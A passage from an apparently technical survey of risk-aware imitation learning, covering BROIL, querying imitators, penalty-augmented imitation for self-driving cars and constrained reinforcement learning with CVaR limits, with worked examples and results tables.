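Crossing has a mean cost of 7.6, so a method that minimises mean cost will cross. A worst-case method would go around, even if the third candidate had a probability of one in a million. The CVaR_0.9 of crossing is (0.08 × 24 + 0.02 × 104) / 0.1 = 40. BROIL's objective for crossing is 7.6λ + 40(1 − λ), which is below 10, the cost of going around, only when λ exceeds about 0.93.

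For a task with a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, BROIL reduces to a linear program. Let c₁, …, c_N be candidates sampled from the posterior, with probabilities p_i, and let J_i = Σ ρ(s, a) c_i(s, a). The program chooses the occupancy measure ρ, the threshold ν and one extra variable z_i per candidate to minimise

λ Σ_i p_i J_i + (1 − λ) ( ν + Σ_i p_i z_i / (1 − α) )

subject to z_i ≥ J_i − ν, z_i ≥ 0, ρ ≥ 0 and, for every state s,

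Σ_a ρ(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′)

The last condition requires the visits to each state to equal the visits that start there plus those that arrive from other states. The probability of an action in a state is then its share of the visits there. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. They chose CVaR partly because the corresponding problem for VaR is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known.

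### Absolute cost or regret

BROIL can also minimise regret, J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), which compares the imitator with the demonstrator under each candidate. The two versions can lead to different actions when the candidates also differ on familiar situations.

Suppose the third candidate also assigns a high cost to ordinary flooring, so that going around costs 210 instead of 10. The CVaR_0.9 of going around rises to 50, compared with 40 for crossing, and crossing also has the lower mean. The absolute version now crosses at every λ. If the demonstrator's route cost the same as going around, the regret of going around is always zero, while the regret of crossing is −6, 14 or −106, depending on the candidate, with a CVaR_0.9 of 10. The regret version therefore goes around unless λ exceeds about 0.61. It treats the demonstrator's familiar route as a safe baseline, even though that route could have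 a high cost.

Brown and colleagues found the same difference in a small grid of red and white cells. The only demonstration stayed on white cells and did not show what to do in the top right corner. They drew 2,000 candidates from the posterior and set α to 0.95. At λ = 0, the regret version avoided red cells, while the absolute version took a shortcut through one because white cells might also carry a penalty.

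Both versions clearly outperformed LPAL and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores risk. However, the researchers evaluated every policy on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against, so the result shows the benefit of BROIL if that posterior is right, but does not test whether it is.

Their other experiment used no demonstrations. A factory's machines aged through four states, and an operator could replace parts or do nothing. The researchers sampled 2,000 cost functions from a prior in which doing nothing had a low average cost but occasionally a very high one, especially for old machines. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts. With λ = 0 and α = 0.99, it always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the second and third. Intermediate values of λ greatly reduced tail risk with a small increase in average cost.

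### The policy-gradient version

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended BROIL to continuous states and actions with unknown dynamics. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and score the same runs under every candidate.
2. Find the threshold ν by trying each candidate's average score.
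3. Update the policy, giving candidates in the tail a weight of λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) and all others a weight of λ, in addition to their posterior probabilities.

With α = 0.95 and λ = 0.8, a candidate in the tail counts six times as much as an equally probable one outside it. PG-BROIL's tail consists of candidates instead of runs, so unlike RAIL, it can learn about the tail from every run. Scoring the runs under many candidates takes more computation but no extra runs.

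In a navigation task, crossing a grey area brought an average bonus of 5 but had a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. The robot drove straight through the area at high λ and almost entirely avoided it at low λ. Training became unstable near λ = 0, where the policy had a worse mean and CVaR than the policy trained with λ = 0.2.

Javed and colleagues then inferred rewards from people's rankings of demonstrations. TrashBot had to collect rubbish without entering a grey area, and learned from three ranked pairs. A robotic arm had to reach a target, and learned from five ranked pairs. Sometimes a region that no demonstration had entered was in the arm's way. The table gives averages and standard deviations per episode.

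| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey area | Arm: steps at target | Arm: steps in unknown region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 | 39.9 ± 62.3 | 11.3 ± 27.4 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 | 5.1 ± 13.0 | 2.3 ± 1.7 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 | 4.6 ± 27.0 | 2.1 ± 1.2 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 | 28.4 ± 37.7 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 94.5 ± 70.1 | 13.5 ± 35.0 |
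| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 102.0 ± 60.5 | 1.7 ± 7.2 |

The most informative comparison is with the mean-reward method, which used the same type of posterior as PG-BROIL. In TrashBot, the mean reward for staying in the white area was about as high as for collecting rubbish, so the robot had little incentive to collect any. Many candidate reward functions in the posterior penalised staying there, and PG-BROIL had to do well under those too. Caution therefore improved ordinary performance as well as safety. On the arm, PG-BROIL spent far less time in the unknown region, but its advantage at the target was small compared with the variation between episodes.

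The comparison with RAIL is less fair. RAIL, GAIL and behavioral cloning received only the better demonstration from each pair, while PG-BROIL also had the rankings and a short list of relevant features.

In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL landed an average of 23.9 more punches than it received, while none of the five other methods exceeded 1.7. Javed and colleagues reported that the best value of λ was 0.3 for Boxing and 0.8 for TrashBot. A developer who does not know the true reward would have no such scores to guide the choice of λ.

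### Better posteriors, and what caution gains from them

BROIL requires a posterior, which takes a lot of computation because many methods have to solve a new planning problem for each candidate reward. QVIRL, a method from Bajgar and colleagues, instead estimates a distribution over Q-values and calculates rewards directly from it. It can learn from raw images. On Atari games, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong method that learns a single estimate.

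The experiment tested cautious policies on 100 random grids, each with five short demonstrations. The table shows rewards on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy under the true reward scores 100. ValueWalk is a slower method that samples from the exact posterior, and AVRIL is an earlier fast approximation. The last two columns use ValueWalk's posterior to evaluate every policy.

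| Posterior and objective | True reward | Mean over candidates | Worst 10% of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 ± 1.8 | 112.1 ± 2.8 | 59.9 ± 2.8 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR_0.9 | 75.8 ± 1.3 | 107.7 ± 3.0 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 ± 2.1 | 106.4 ± 3.2 | 49.0 ± 3.9 |
| QVIRL, CVaR_0.9 | 66.9 ± 1.9 | 89.6 ± 3.3 | 49.7 ± 2.8 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 ± 4.8 | 5.4 ± 2.7 | −86.3 ± 3.4 |
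| AVRIL, CVaR_0.9 | 36.7 ± 1.1 | 27.1 ± 1.4 | 14.0 ± 1.3 |

Optimising CVaR improved the tail only slightly for ValueWalk and QVIRL, by less than the standard errors. With QVIRL, it also reduced the mean over candidates by about 17 points. Optimising CVaR helped far more with AVRIL, whose posterior was badly overconfident. AVRIL's 90% ranges contained the true reward only 52% of the time, compared with 90% for QVIRL. Bajgar and colleagues write that optimising CVaR lowered average return for all methods, but their table shows that it raised AVRIL's.

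The truly best policy scored only −4.1 on the worst 10% of candidates because it entered states that the demonstrations had not shown to be safe, so a cautious learner would reject it. More demonstrations could remove that doubt, and Bajgar and colleagues also used QVIRL to choose where to request them. In a simulated moon landing, this worked substantially better than choosing starting points at random.

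### Handing control back to the demonstrator

An imitator can also ask for help while it is acting. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, maintain a posterior over the demonstrator's possible policies, with no need to infer a reward. At each step, their imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the candidate policies by posterior weight, and keeps those whose weight is at least κ times the total weight of all candidates ranked no lower. (The paper calls this threshold α.)
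2. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept policies assigns to that action.
3. It uses the remaining probability to hand control to the demonstrator, and learns from the demonstrator's choice.

Suppose one kept policy brakes with probability 0.9 and swerves with probability 0.1, and another does so with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, swerves with probability 0.1 and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the first policy is the demonstrator's, the total probability of swerving is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13.

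More generally, if the true policy is among those kept, a query probability of θ can raise an action's total probability to at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. These factors multiply over a run, so three steps with θ = 0.3 could make an event at most about 2.2 times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator, and an event the demonstrator would never cause remains impossible.

The guarantee therefore depends on queries becoming rare. If w is the prior weight of the true policy and |A| is the number of actions, Cohen and colleagues prove that

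E[Σ_t θ_t³] ≤ |A| κ⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Since the sum is finite, the query probability must approach zero, although queries may never stop. The true policy stays in the kept set forever with probability at least 1 − κ/w. When it does, the bound on a bad event's probability falls towards zero, though very slowly, as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator.

These results hold even if the environment never restarts and the demonstrator acts partly at random. The bound on bad events also requires actions to have the same effects whoever chooses them.

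In a toy example, a travel agent recommended restaurants to three clients who would quit if the choices did not match their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million candidate policies, with κ = 10⁻¹⁴. Across 20 random seeds, it made about 487 queries in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Clients needed recommendations on about three-eighths of the steps, and the imitator made queries on about 4% of those. If all candidates started with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The theorem guarantees that queries become rare, but gives no useful estimate of how many an imitator will need.

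Unlike BROIL, this imitator needs a demonstrator available to query, and it copies the demonstrator's bad habits. BROIL can act alone and may outperform the demonstrator, but it has to choose an action even when its candidate reward functions conflict completely.

Some assumption about the demonstrator is unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proved that, in general, an algorithm must either query a mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, both the query rate and the shortfall in safety can approach zero.

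Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to earning high reward in environments with infinitely many states. Their agent transfers what it learns between similar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. The bound on its total shortfall over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the dimension of the state space. Ignoring constants, the bound on the average shortfall per step falls to about 3% of its initial value after a million steps when n = 1, but only to about 53% when n = 10.

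### If the truth is not among the hypotheses

BROIL can guard only against candidate reward functions in its posterior. If the designer describes floors by dirt and distance alone, no candidate can penalise marks on a rug, and even λ = 0 offers no protection. Javed and colleagues supplied the relevant features in all three of their tests that used demonstrations, so those tests did not cover this failure. Sampling can also miss a dangerous candidate. One with a probability of 1 in 2,000 has about a 37% chance of being absent from 2,000 independent samples. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

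*Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) gets a broader prior from a vision-language model and combines it with videos of people, treating the places they avoid and the detours they take as evidence of risk. This prior may cover more hazards, but the robot still depends on the model to recognise them.

The querying imitator has the same weakness. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda assume that the candidates include the demonstrator's exact policy, and acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. The developer must also set κ well below that policy's prior weight, which is unknown. A 2021 forum post announcing the work, michaelcohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, led to a long debate about these requirements. Koen Holtman gave the example of 10¹⁰ equally likely candidates. The imitator keeps all of them if κ = 10⁻¹¹, but only 10,000 if κ = 10⁻⁴, which leaves a one-in-a-million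 chance that the true policy is included.

Paul Christiano raised a problem that remains even when the imitator's hypotheses include the true policy. Wrong hypotheses could each predict perfectly until a different critical moment, so the imitator might need a separate query to eliminate each one. If such hypotheses can be 100 bits shorter than the correct one, there could be about 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Cohen replied that most wrong hypotheses would fail on early data, and that one query could eliminate all those that fail at the same moment. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) later answered six arguments that advanced imitators of humans risk causing human extinction, including an earlier one by Christiano.

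The exact algorithm is also impractical to run with a very broad class of hypotheses. A developer could approximate it with several neural networks and ask for help when they disagree, but in the forum debate Vlad Mikulik warned that the networks might all make the same mistake. Cohen agreed, and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues still describe a practical approximation as an open problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). They are reluctant to endorse using a group of networks where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

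## Adding a hand-written reward to imitation

A developer who is unsure of a demonstrator's full goal may still know parts of it, such as that a car should stay on the road and avoid other vehicles. The developer can write a reward or penalty for these requirements and add it to the imitation objective, without having to infer them from recordings.

### What recordings of good driving leave out

Good drivers avoid collisions and seldom enter situations where one is likely, so recordings of their driving contain very few of either. In *Human-Like Autonomous Driving on Dense Traffic*, Yildirim and Fallah (2023) point out that GAIL's discriminator may therefore judge critical situations badly.

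The discriminator scores only how closely the imitator resembles the expert, so it may give a 20 cm drift from the expert's line much the same score beside a parked car as beside an empty lane. Adding a collision penalty to the reward distinguishes the two cases. The penalty works even if no demonstration contains a crash, as long as the imitator can crash in a simulator during training.

### The combined objective

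Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, added a hand-written reward to GAIL. Their main aim was to separate the different driving styles in a set of demonstrations, and their objective has another term for that purpose. Without that term, and with a penalty p(s, a) in place of the reward, the objective is

min over π, max over D of { E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π) + w E_π[p(s, a)] }

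The first three terms are GAIL's, and w is the weight on the penalty. The discriminator trains as before, but the policy now learns to reduce log D(s, a) + w p(s, a) at each step. Li and colleagues added the penalty because an imitator that only copies is limited by its expert's ability, and because a designer who cannot write a complete reward can often still name some things to avoid.

Suppose an expert always takes the bridge road, and the designer sets a penalty of 1 for each accident. A bridge trip has an expected penalty of 0.05. Ignoring entropy, the imitator takes the bridge on every trip until the weight w reaches about 14, because taking another road would make it easier to distinguish from the expert. Above that weight, it takes the bridge on a fraction 1/(e^(0.05w) − 1) of trips, which is 58% at w = 20 and 5% at w = 60. The weight sets how much resemblance to the expert the designer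 will give up to avoid an accident, but it does not set a limit on accidents.

The penalty term is also an average. Ten accidents in one run add as much to it as one accident in each of ten runs, so unlike RAIL's CVaR term, it puts no extra weight on the worst runs. It can still reduce tail risk if the penalised events are what make the worst runs bad.

Li and colleagues tested the idea in a racing simulator, with 20 demonstrations from a person who drove as fast as possible without crashing. They measured how far the car travelled before a collision, up to a time limit. The average distance was 1,227 with the added reward, 1,124 without it and 1,204 for the human driver. But the reward in this test was for speed. A faster car covers more ground before it crashes or runs out of time, so the 9% gain is not clear evidence of safer driving.

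### Penalties for simulated traffic

To test self-driving cars in simulation, developers need realistic simulated drivers. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) found that a GAIL policy trained to drive a single car among recorded traffic did badly when it controlled many cars at once, because the neighbouring cars no longer behaved as they had in training. The paper's solution, PS-GAIL, trains one shared policy for all the cars and gradually increases their number to 100.

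The simulated cars still collided, left the road and braked hard too often, so Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) added penalties for these three events in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*. They called the method reward-augmented imitation learning (RAIL) and noted that Santara and colleagues' method has the same name. The two methods have little in common beyond GAIL, since the driving method has no CVaR term.

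The penalty has two versions, both scaled by a number R:

| Event | Binary penalty | Smooth penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | R | R |
| Leaving the road | R once the car is 0.1 m past the edge | Rises from 0 to R, starting 0.5 m inside the edge |
| Hard braking | R/2 from 3 m/s² | Rises from 0 to R/2 between 2 and 3 m/s² |

If several penalties apply at once, the car receives only the largest. With R = 1,000, for example, braking at 2.5 m/s² has a smooth penalty of 250. If the car is also close enough to the road edge for a penalty of 500, the total is 500 instead of 750. One drawback is that a car that has already left the road receives no further penalty for hitting another vehicle.

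The binary penalty applies only once the car drives off the road, so the learning algorithm has to determine which earlier actions caused it. The smooth penalty starts earlier and grows as the car approaches the edge. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) expected this to make those actions easier to identify.

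The derivation starts from a strict rule that the policy must never visit forbidden state-action pairs. The penalty then replaces this rule, so R acts as a Lagrange multiplier that the designer fixes in advance. The convergence proof in the 2019 paper covers the strict rule under idealised assumptions. A finite penalty may still allow some violations.

The researchers trained on 15 minutes of recorded traffic from a California highway and tested on another 30 minutes. In each 20-second test, the policy controlled 100 cars. They tried values of R up to 5,000 and chose 2,000 for the binary penalty and 1,000 for the smooth one.

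With a penalty added, collisions, off-road driving and hard braking were all less common than with PS-GAIL, which had none. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show the rates in a chart without giving numbers. They call the smooth penalty's reductions in off-road driving and hard braking significant.

The penalties reduced the events they targeted, as expected. More surprisingly, they also made the cars behave more like human drivers. The cars' speeds and positions stayed closer to those of the recorded cars throughout the 20 seconds. Their lane changes and the gaps between them were also more realistic, although no penalty covered either, possibly because a car that leaves the road or hits another enters situations that the recordings barely cover, so avoiding those events also helps it imitate. The researchers trained three policies for each setting and kept the best, so the comparison does not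 show how a typical training run would turn out.

### Difficult scenarios in San Francisco

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested the combination on a much larger scale at Waymo, a self-driving car company. They used behavioural cloning instead of a discriminator. Written in costs and leaving out an entropy term, their objective is

min over π of { E_π[Σ_t γ^t p(s_t)] − λ E_πE[log π(a|s)] }

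where λ is now the weight on imitation. In states that the demonstrations cover, both terms guide the policy. Elsewhere it relies mainly on the penalty, which is the sum of two parts:

- For other vehicles, the penalty is zero at a distance of 1 m or more and rises to 1 at contact.
- For the road edge, it is zero when the car is at least 1 m inside, 1 at the edge, and 2 when the car is 1 m or more outside.

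Neither part depends on speed, so a scrape and a serious crash have the same penalty per step.

Lu and colleagues split data from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into 10-second segments. A separate classifier estimated how likely an existing Waymo planner was to crash, or nearly crash, in each segment. The researchers used these estimates to rank the segments by difficulty.

The table shows the percentage of segments with at least one collision or off-road event, for policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments. The ranges are standard deviations over three random seeds. MGAIL is a version of GAIL that uses a differentiable simulator. Route progress is the distance travelled as a percentage of the human driver's.

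| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79 ± 0.82 | 3.45 ± 0.72 | 2.71 ± 0.57 | 3.64 ± 0.31 | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21 ± 0.95 | 2.57 ± 0.52 | 2.20 ± 0.52 | 2.45 ± 0.35 | 97% |
| Penalty only | 4.33 ± 0.47 | 4.11 ± 0.63 | 3.66 ± 0.47 | 5.60 ± 0.86 | 71% |
| Cloning and penalty | 2.59 ± 0.31 | 2.01 ± 0.29 | 1.76 ± 0.20 | 2.81 ± 0.26 | 88% |

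On the hardest 1%, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods. Its advantage shrank on easier sets, and across all segments MGAIL did slightly better. When the researchers trained on the full dataset instead, MGAIL's lead across all segments grew, with a failure rate of 2.48% against 3.35%. The penalty therefore helped most where good demonstrations were scarce, and there is no sign that it made the combined method safer than MGAIL in ordinary driving.

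The combined method also covered less of the route than either imitation method, which may partly explain its safety. Adding a small reward for progress substantially increased the distance covered with little loss of safety, but a large one made performance worse.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

More imitation is not always a substitute for a penalty. In *Lao Siji*, a 2026 project that adapts the driving system openpilot, a variant trained with a longer period of imitation on fixed recordings predicted the recorded paths most accurately among comparable variants. But it also added the most scenes with a score of zero for an at-fault failure.

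Lu and colleagues alternated between the two kinds of training. Several driving systems from 2026 instead complete the imitation stage first and then improve the policy by reinforcement learning. To keep the new policy π close to the imitation policy π₀, some of them add a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ:

min over π of { E_π[p] + β KL(π ‖ π₀) }

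For a single decision, the best policy multiplies π₀'s probability for each action by exp(−p/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the imitation policy brakes late half the time and early the other half, and the expected penalty is 1 for braking late and 0 for braking early. Late braking falls to 38% of decisions with β = 2, and to 3% with β = 0.3. An action the imitation policy never takes still has zero probability, however safe it is.

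*Apollo World* (2026) uses a KL weight of 0.3 and continues to train on two imitation losses, with weights of 0.5 and 0.1. Its reward penalises collisions, passing too close to obstacles, slow progress and departures from the recorded motion. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a driving challenge, uses a KL weight of 0.02. The two KL weights are not directly comparable because the rewards may have different scales. *AXE* freezes the policy's original 48.3 million parameters and trains only about half a million new ones.

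*CLEAR* (2026) restricts the changes in another way, by learning corrections to the path and speed that an existing driving model proposes. All of these systems need a simulator that responds to the policy's actions, and running one can take a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning takes many steps, and a policy that drives from camera images needs newly rendered images at each one (*OPTED*, 2026). *OPTED* reduces the computation by using a teacher that needs no rendering and labels the states the imitator visits, much as the expert does in DAgger.

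### Cloning with a CVaR term

The driving methods all reduce an average penalty. Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025), in *RAMAC*, combined cloning with a penalty on the tail. Their method, the Risk-Aware Multimodal Actor-Critic, learns from fixed recordings without a simulator, but every recorded step must include its reward. In costs, the objective is

min over π of { −E_data[log π(a|s)] + η E[CVaR_α(Z(s, a))] }

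Z(s, a) is the total cost still to come after action a in state s, and η is the weight on the tail. The researchers set α to 0.9. Training repeats two steps:

1. Update a critic that estimates the quantiles of Z from the recorded rewards.
2. Adjust the policy to copy the recorded actions while reducing the average of the worst 10% of the critic's quantiles.

Unlike RAIL, the method uses real costs. It also takes the CVaR separately at each recorded state, so its objective differs from the CVaR of a whole run.

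The cloning term keeps the policy close to actions for which the critic has data. Without it, the policy could move to unfamiliar actions that the critic wrongly rates as safe. Fukazawa and colleagues prove that if the KL divergence from the recorded behaviour to the policy is K in some state, the policy chooses actions outside the recorded range with probability at most 1 − e^(−K), or about 10% when K = 0.1. This bound covers one decision at a time, and the main version of the method replaces the log-probability with a related loss, so the bound does not guarantee safety over a whole run.

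In a toy problem with 10,000 recorded actions, 80% were risky, earning a reward of about 9 but with a 5% chance of a penalty of 40. The other 20% were safe and earned about 5. The risky actions were better on average (7 compared with 5), but the worst 10% of their outcomes averaged about −11. Methods that ignored risk mostly favoured the risky actions. The new method began by copying both groups and then moved almost entirely to the safe one, as intended.

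The researchers also removed each term in turn on two simulated robots with random penalties. The table gives rewards, so higher is better. The last column instead gives the share of actions unlike any in the data for similar states.

| Task | Objective | Mean | Worst 10% of runs | Unfamiliar actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Cloning and CVaR | 518.7 | 341.0 | 2.1% |
| HalfCheetah | Cloning only | 485.9 | 269.5 | 2.4% |
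| HalfCheetah | CVaR only | 2.9 | −28.3 | 13.0% |
| Walker2d | Cloning and CVaR | 585.9 | 128.3 | 0.5% |
| Walker2d | Cloning only | 617.3 | −95.6 | 0.5% |
| Walker2d | CVaR only | −14.4 | −53.0 | 62.9% |

On Walker2d, the CVaR term raised the average of the worst runs by 224 and lowered the overall mean by 31. This is direct evidence that a tail term can improve cloning's worst runs, though it comes from only three random seeds. CVaR alone failed on both tasks.

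The comparison with other methods is less consistent. In the main results, Fukazawa and colleagues' method had the best mean and the best tail on all six datasets, though each tail figure averages only the worst five of 50 runs. A second evaluation used runs of up to 1,000 steps and tested every method at a fixed point in training, so that none could benefit from stopping at a good moment. In that evaluation, the method had the best tail on only two of the six datasets. On one Walker2d dataset, its worst runs averaged −310 ± 247, worse than those of five of the six alternatives.

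### How a hand-written reward can fail

A penalty covers only the hazards its designer thought of. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures each from MGAIL and their combined method. The combined method had fewer side scrapes (8 compared with 16) and off-road failures (2 compared with 8), which its penalty was meant to reduce. But it had 7 collisions caused by entering another lane wrongly, while MGAIL had none, and other vehicles hit it 15 times, compared with 6 for MGAIL. The other vehicles replayed recorded movements and could not react, so some of these crashes might not happen on a real road.

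The labels used to train the planner in *AXE* omit the state of traffic lights, so the car can drive through a red light. The criteria for choosing a path also omit ride comfort, so the driving can be less smooth than a person's.

A policy may also reduce the penalty in ways the designer did not want. Yildirim and Fallah added a collision penalty to GAIL and tested it on recorded German motorway traffic. Average collisions fell from 34.67 to 30.35, but partly because the policy coasted on empty stretches of road. Its average speed was 91 km/h, compared with 104 km/h for human drivers and 123 km/h for GAIL without the penalty. Plain behavioural cloning had only 11.43 collisions, so a penalty does not necessarily make up for poor imitation. The other cars in this simulator could not react either.

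Rewarding progress discourages such behaviour but conflicts with safety. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tests this in a planner that corrects a learned driving policy's path. Removing the progress term reduced collisions, even per kilometre, but the car also moved forward much less. Pushing a car to keep up its speed can also be dangerous. In *Lao Siji*, the final policy was ahead of the human driver's timing in 31 of the 35 at-fault front collisions where that timing was known, by a median of 2.0 seconds. Hand-written rules about pace and minimum speed may have contributed, but no experiment removed those rules alone.

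If the penalty dominates, the imitator may no longer drive like a person. Lu and colleagues' penalty-only policy swerved and accelerated abruptly, and in one scenario it slowed in the middle of an intersection and the car behind ran into it. Other road users rely on drivers behaving predictably, so unusual driving can be a hazard even when it follows every written rule. In simulated traffic, a penalty can also remove too much of the hard braking that human drivers sometimes do, and a self-driving car that passes its tests in the simulator may then be unprepared for real traffic.

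These problems make the weight hard to choose. Lu and colleagues got their best results by balancing imitation and penalty, but they had to find the balance by trial and error, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues did with R. Such a search requires a separate measure of good driving and enough test runs to detect rare failures. The right weight can also change with the task. In the bridge example, the weight must reach about 14 before the imitator leaves the bridge when the accident probability is 0.05, and about 69 when it is 0.01. Lu and colleagues suggest enforcing safety as an explicit constraint in future work.

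## Imitating under stated safety limits

A developer who knows how much harm is acceptable can set that amount as a limit and let the training algorithm find the penalty weight, rather than choosing the weight by trial and error. RS-GAIL instead takes its limit from the expert's tail risk.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process has two costs. The policy minimises the expected value of the first, C, as before. The second, the safety cost S, is also a sum over the steps of a run, and its average must not exceed a limit b:

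min over π of E[C], subject to E[S] ≤ b

In imitation learning, C can measure how far the policy departs from the expert. The most common approach, primal-dual training, moves the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

max over λ ≥ 0, min over π of { E[C] + λ ( E[S] − b ) }

Training repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the policy to reduce C + λS.
2. Run the new policy and measure its average safety cost, Ŝ.
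3. Replace λ with λ + η(Ŝ − b), or with 0 if the result is negative. The number η is a step size.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation", which rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once the policy is back under it. *CSPO* (2026) points out that λ accumulates past violations, so it can stay high for a while after the policy becomes safe.

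Suppose the bridge road costs 10 in travel time and the safe road costs 16. Each accident now has a separate safety cost of 1, and the limit is 0.02 accidents per trip. The bridge averages 0.05, so the best policy takes it on 40% of trips. But the bridge has the lower combined cost whenever the multiplier λ is below 120, and the safe road does whenever λ is above 120. With a step size η of 1,000 and a starting value of 105, λ moves through 135, 115, 145 and 125, then returns to 105. The driver takes the bridge in two of these five rounds, so the average over the cycle meets the limit exactly, but each round's policy either has 2.5 times the permitted accidents or never uses the bridge.

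Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, explain that guarantees for primal-dual methods usually apply to a random mixture of all the policies from training. Using the mixture requires storing every policy, and the one drawn at random may break the limit badly. They add an entropy term, which makes the policy change gradually as λ changes, and a penalty on λ itself. They prove that with these changes the final policy comes within ε of the best objective and of the limit after about 1/ε^3.5 policy-gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and a simple class of policies, but not deep neural networks. For deep networks, *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to make λ respond to the current violation and its rate of change as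 well as to the accumulated violation.

### Four kinds of limit

A developer may want to limit something other than average safety cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven types of constraint, including limits on expected cost, on the probability of a violation and on what happens at every step. Other researchers limit CVaR.

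McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a maze that shows how these limits differ. A short path to the goal has a safety cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the learner cannot see the guard in advance. A longer path always costs 4. Suppose the guard is present in 15% of runs and the developer chooses a limit of 5:

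| Limit | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 5 | Met (4.7) | Met (4) |
| At most 5% of runs cost more than 5 | Broken (15%) | Met (0%) |
| CVaR_0.95 at most 5 | Broken (20) | Met (4) |
| No visited state costs more than 5 | Broken whenever the guard is present | Met |

A CVaR limit is stricter than the first two. CVaR_0.95 is never lower than the mean or VaR_0.95, so keeping it at or below 5 also keeps the mean and at least 95% of runs at or below 5. The reverse is not true. If the guard appeared in only 4% of runs, the short path would meet the 5% limit on violations, but its CVaR_0.95 would be 16.4.

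Limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state are hard to enforce directly, so some methods limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. The probability can never exceed that number, so this substitute is safe, but it is sometimes far too strict. If a car leaves the road in 1% of runs and stays off it for 100 steps each time, the expected number of unsafe steps is 1, although the probability of a violation is 0.01.

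*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) notes that most standard methods limit only the expected cost. It also points to SL-SAC, a method that adjusts its multiplier according to CVaR but whose results on a standard set of safety tasks include only average costs.

### CVaR limits and cautious exploration

A learner with a CVaR limit can become too cautious to find a good policy. McCarthy and colleagues tested this in the maze with a limit of 5 on CVaR_0.95, training each method ten times. A method that limited only the mean always took the short path. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit CVaR, should have taken the long path but often learned to take neither path.

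The researchers attribute this to an overestimate of the long path's cost. Such an error can persist because a policy that avoids the path collects no data to correct it.

Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC) trains several networks to estimate the distribution of future safety cost. Where the networks disagree, ORAC explores using a low estimate, their average minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Suppose two networks put the CVaR of an action at 4 and 8, and the average of 6 is over the limit. With a multiple of 2, the low estimate is 6 − 2 × 2 = 2, so ORAC is more willing to try the action. It also uses a high estimate of the reward. These optimistic estimates affect only which actions ORAC tries during training, and the final policy still has to meet the CVaR limit.

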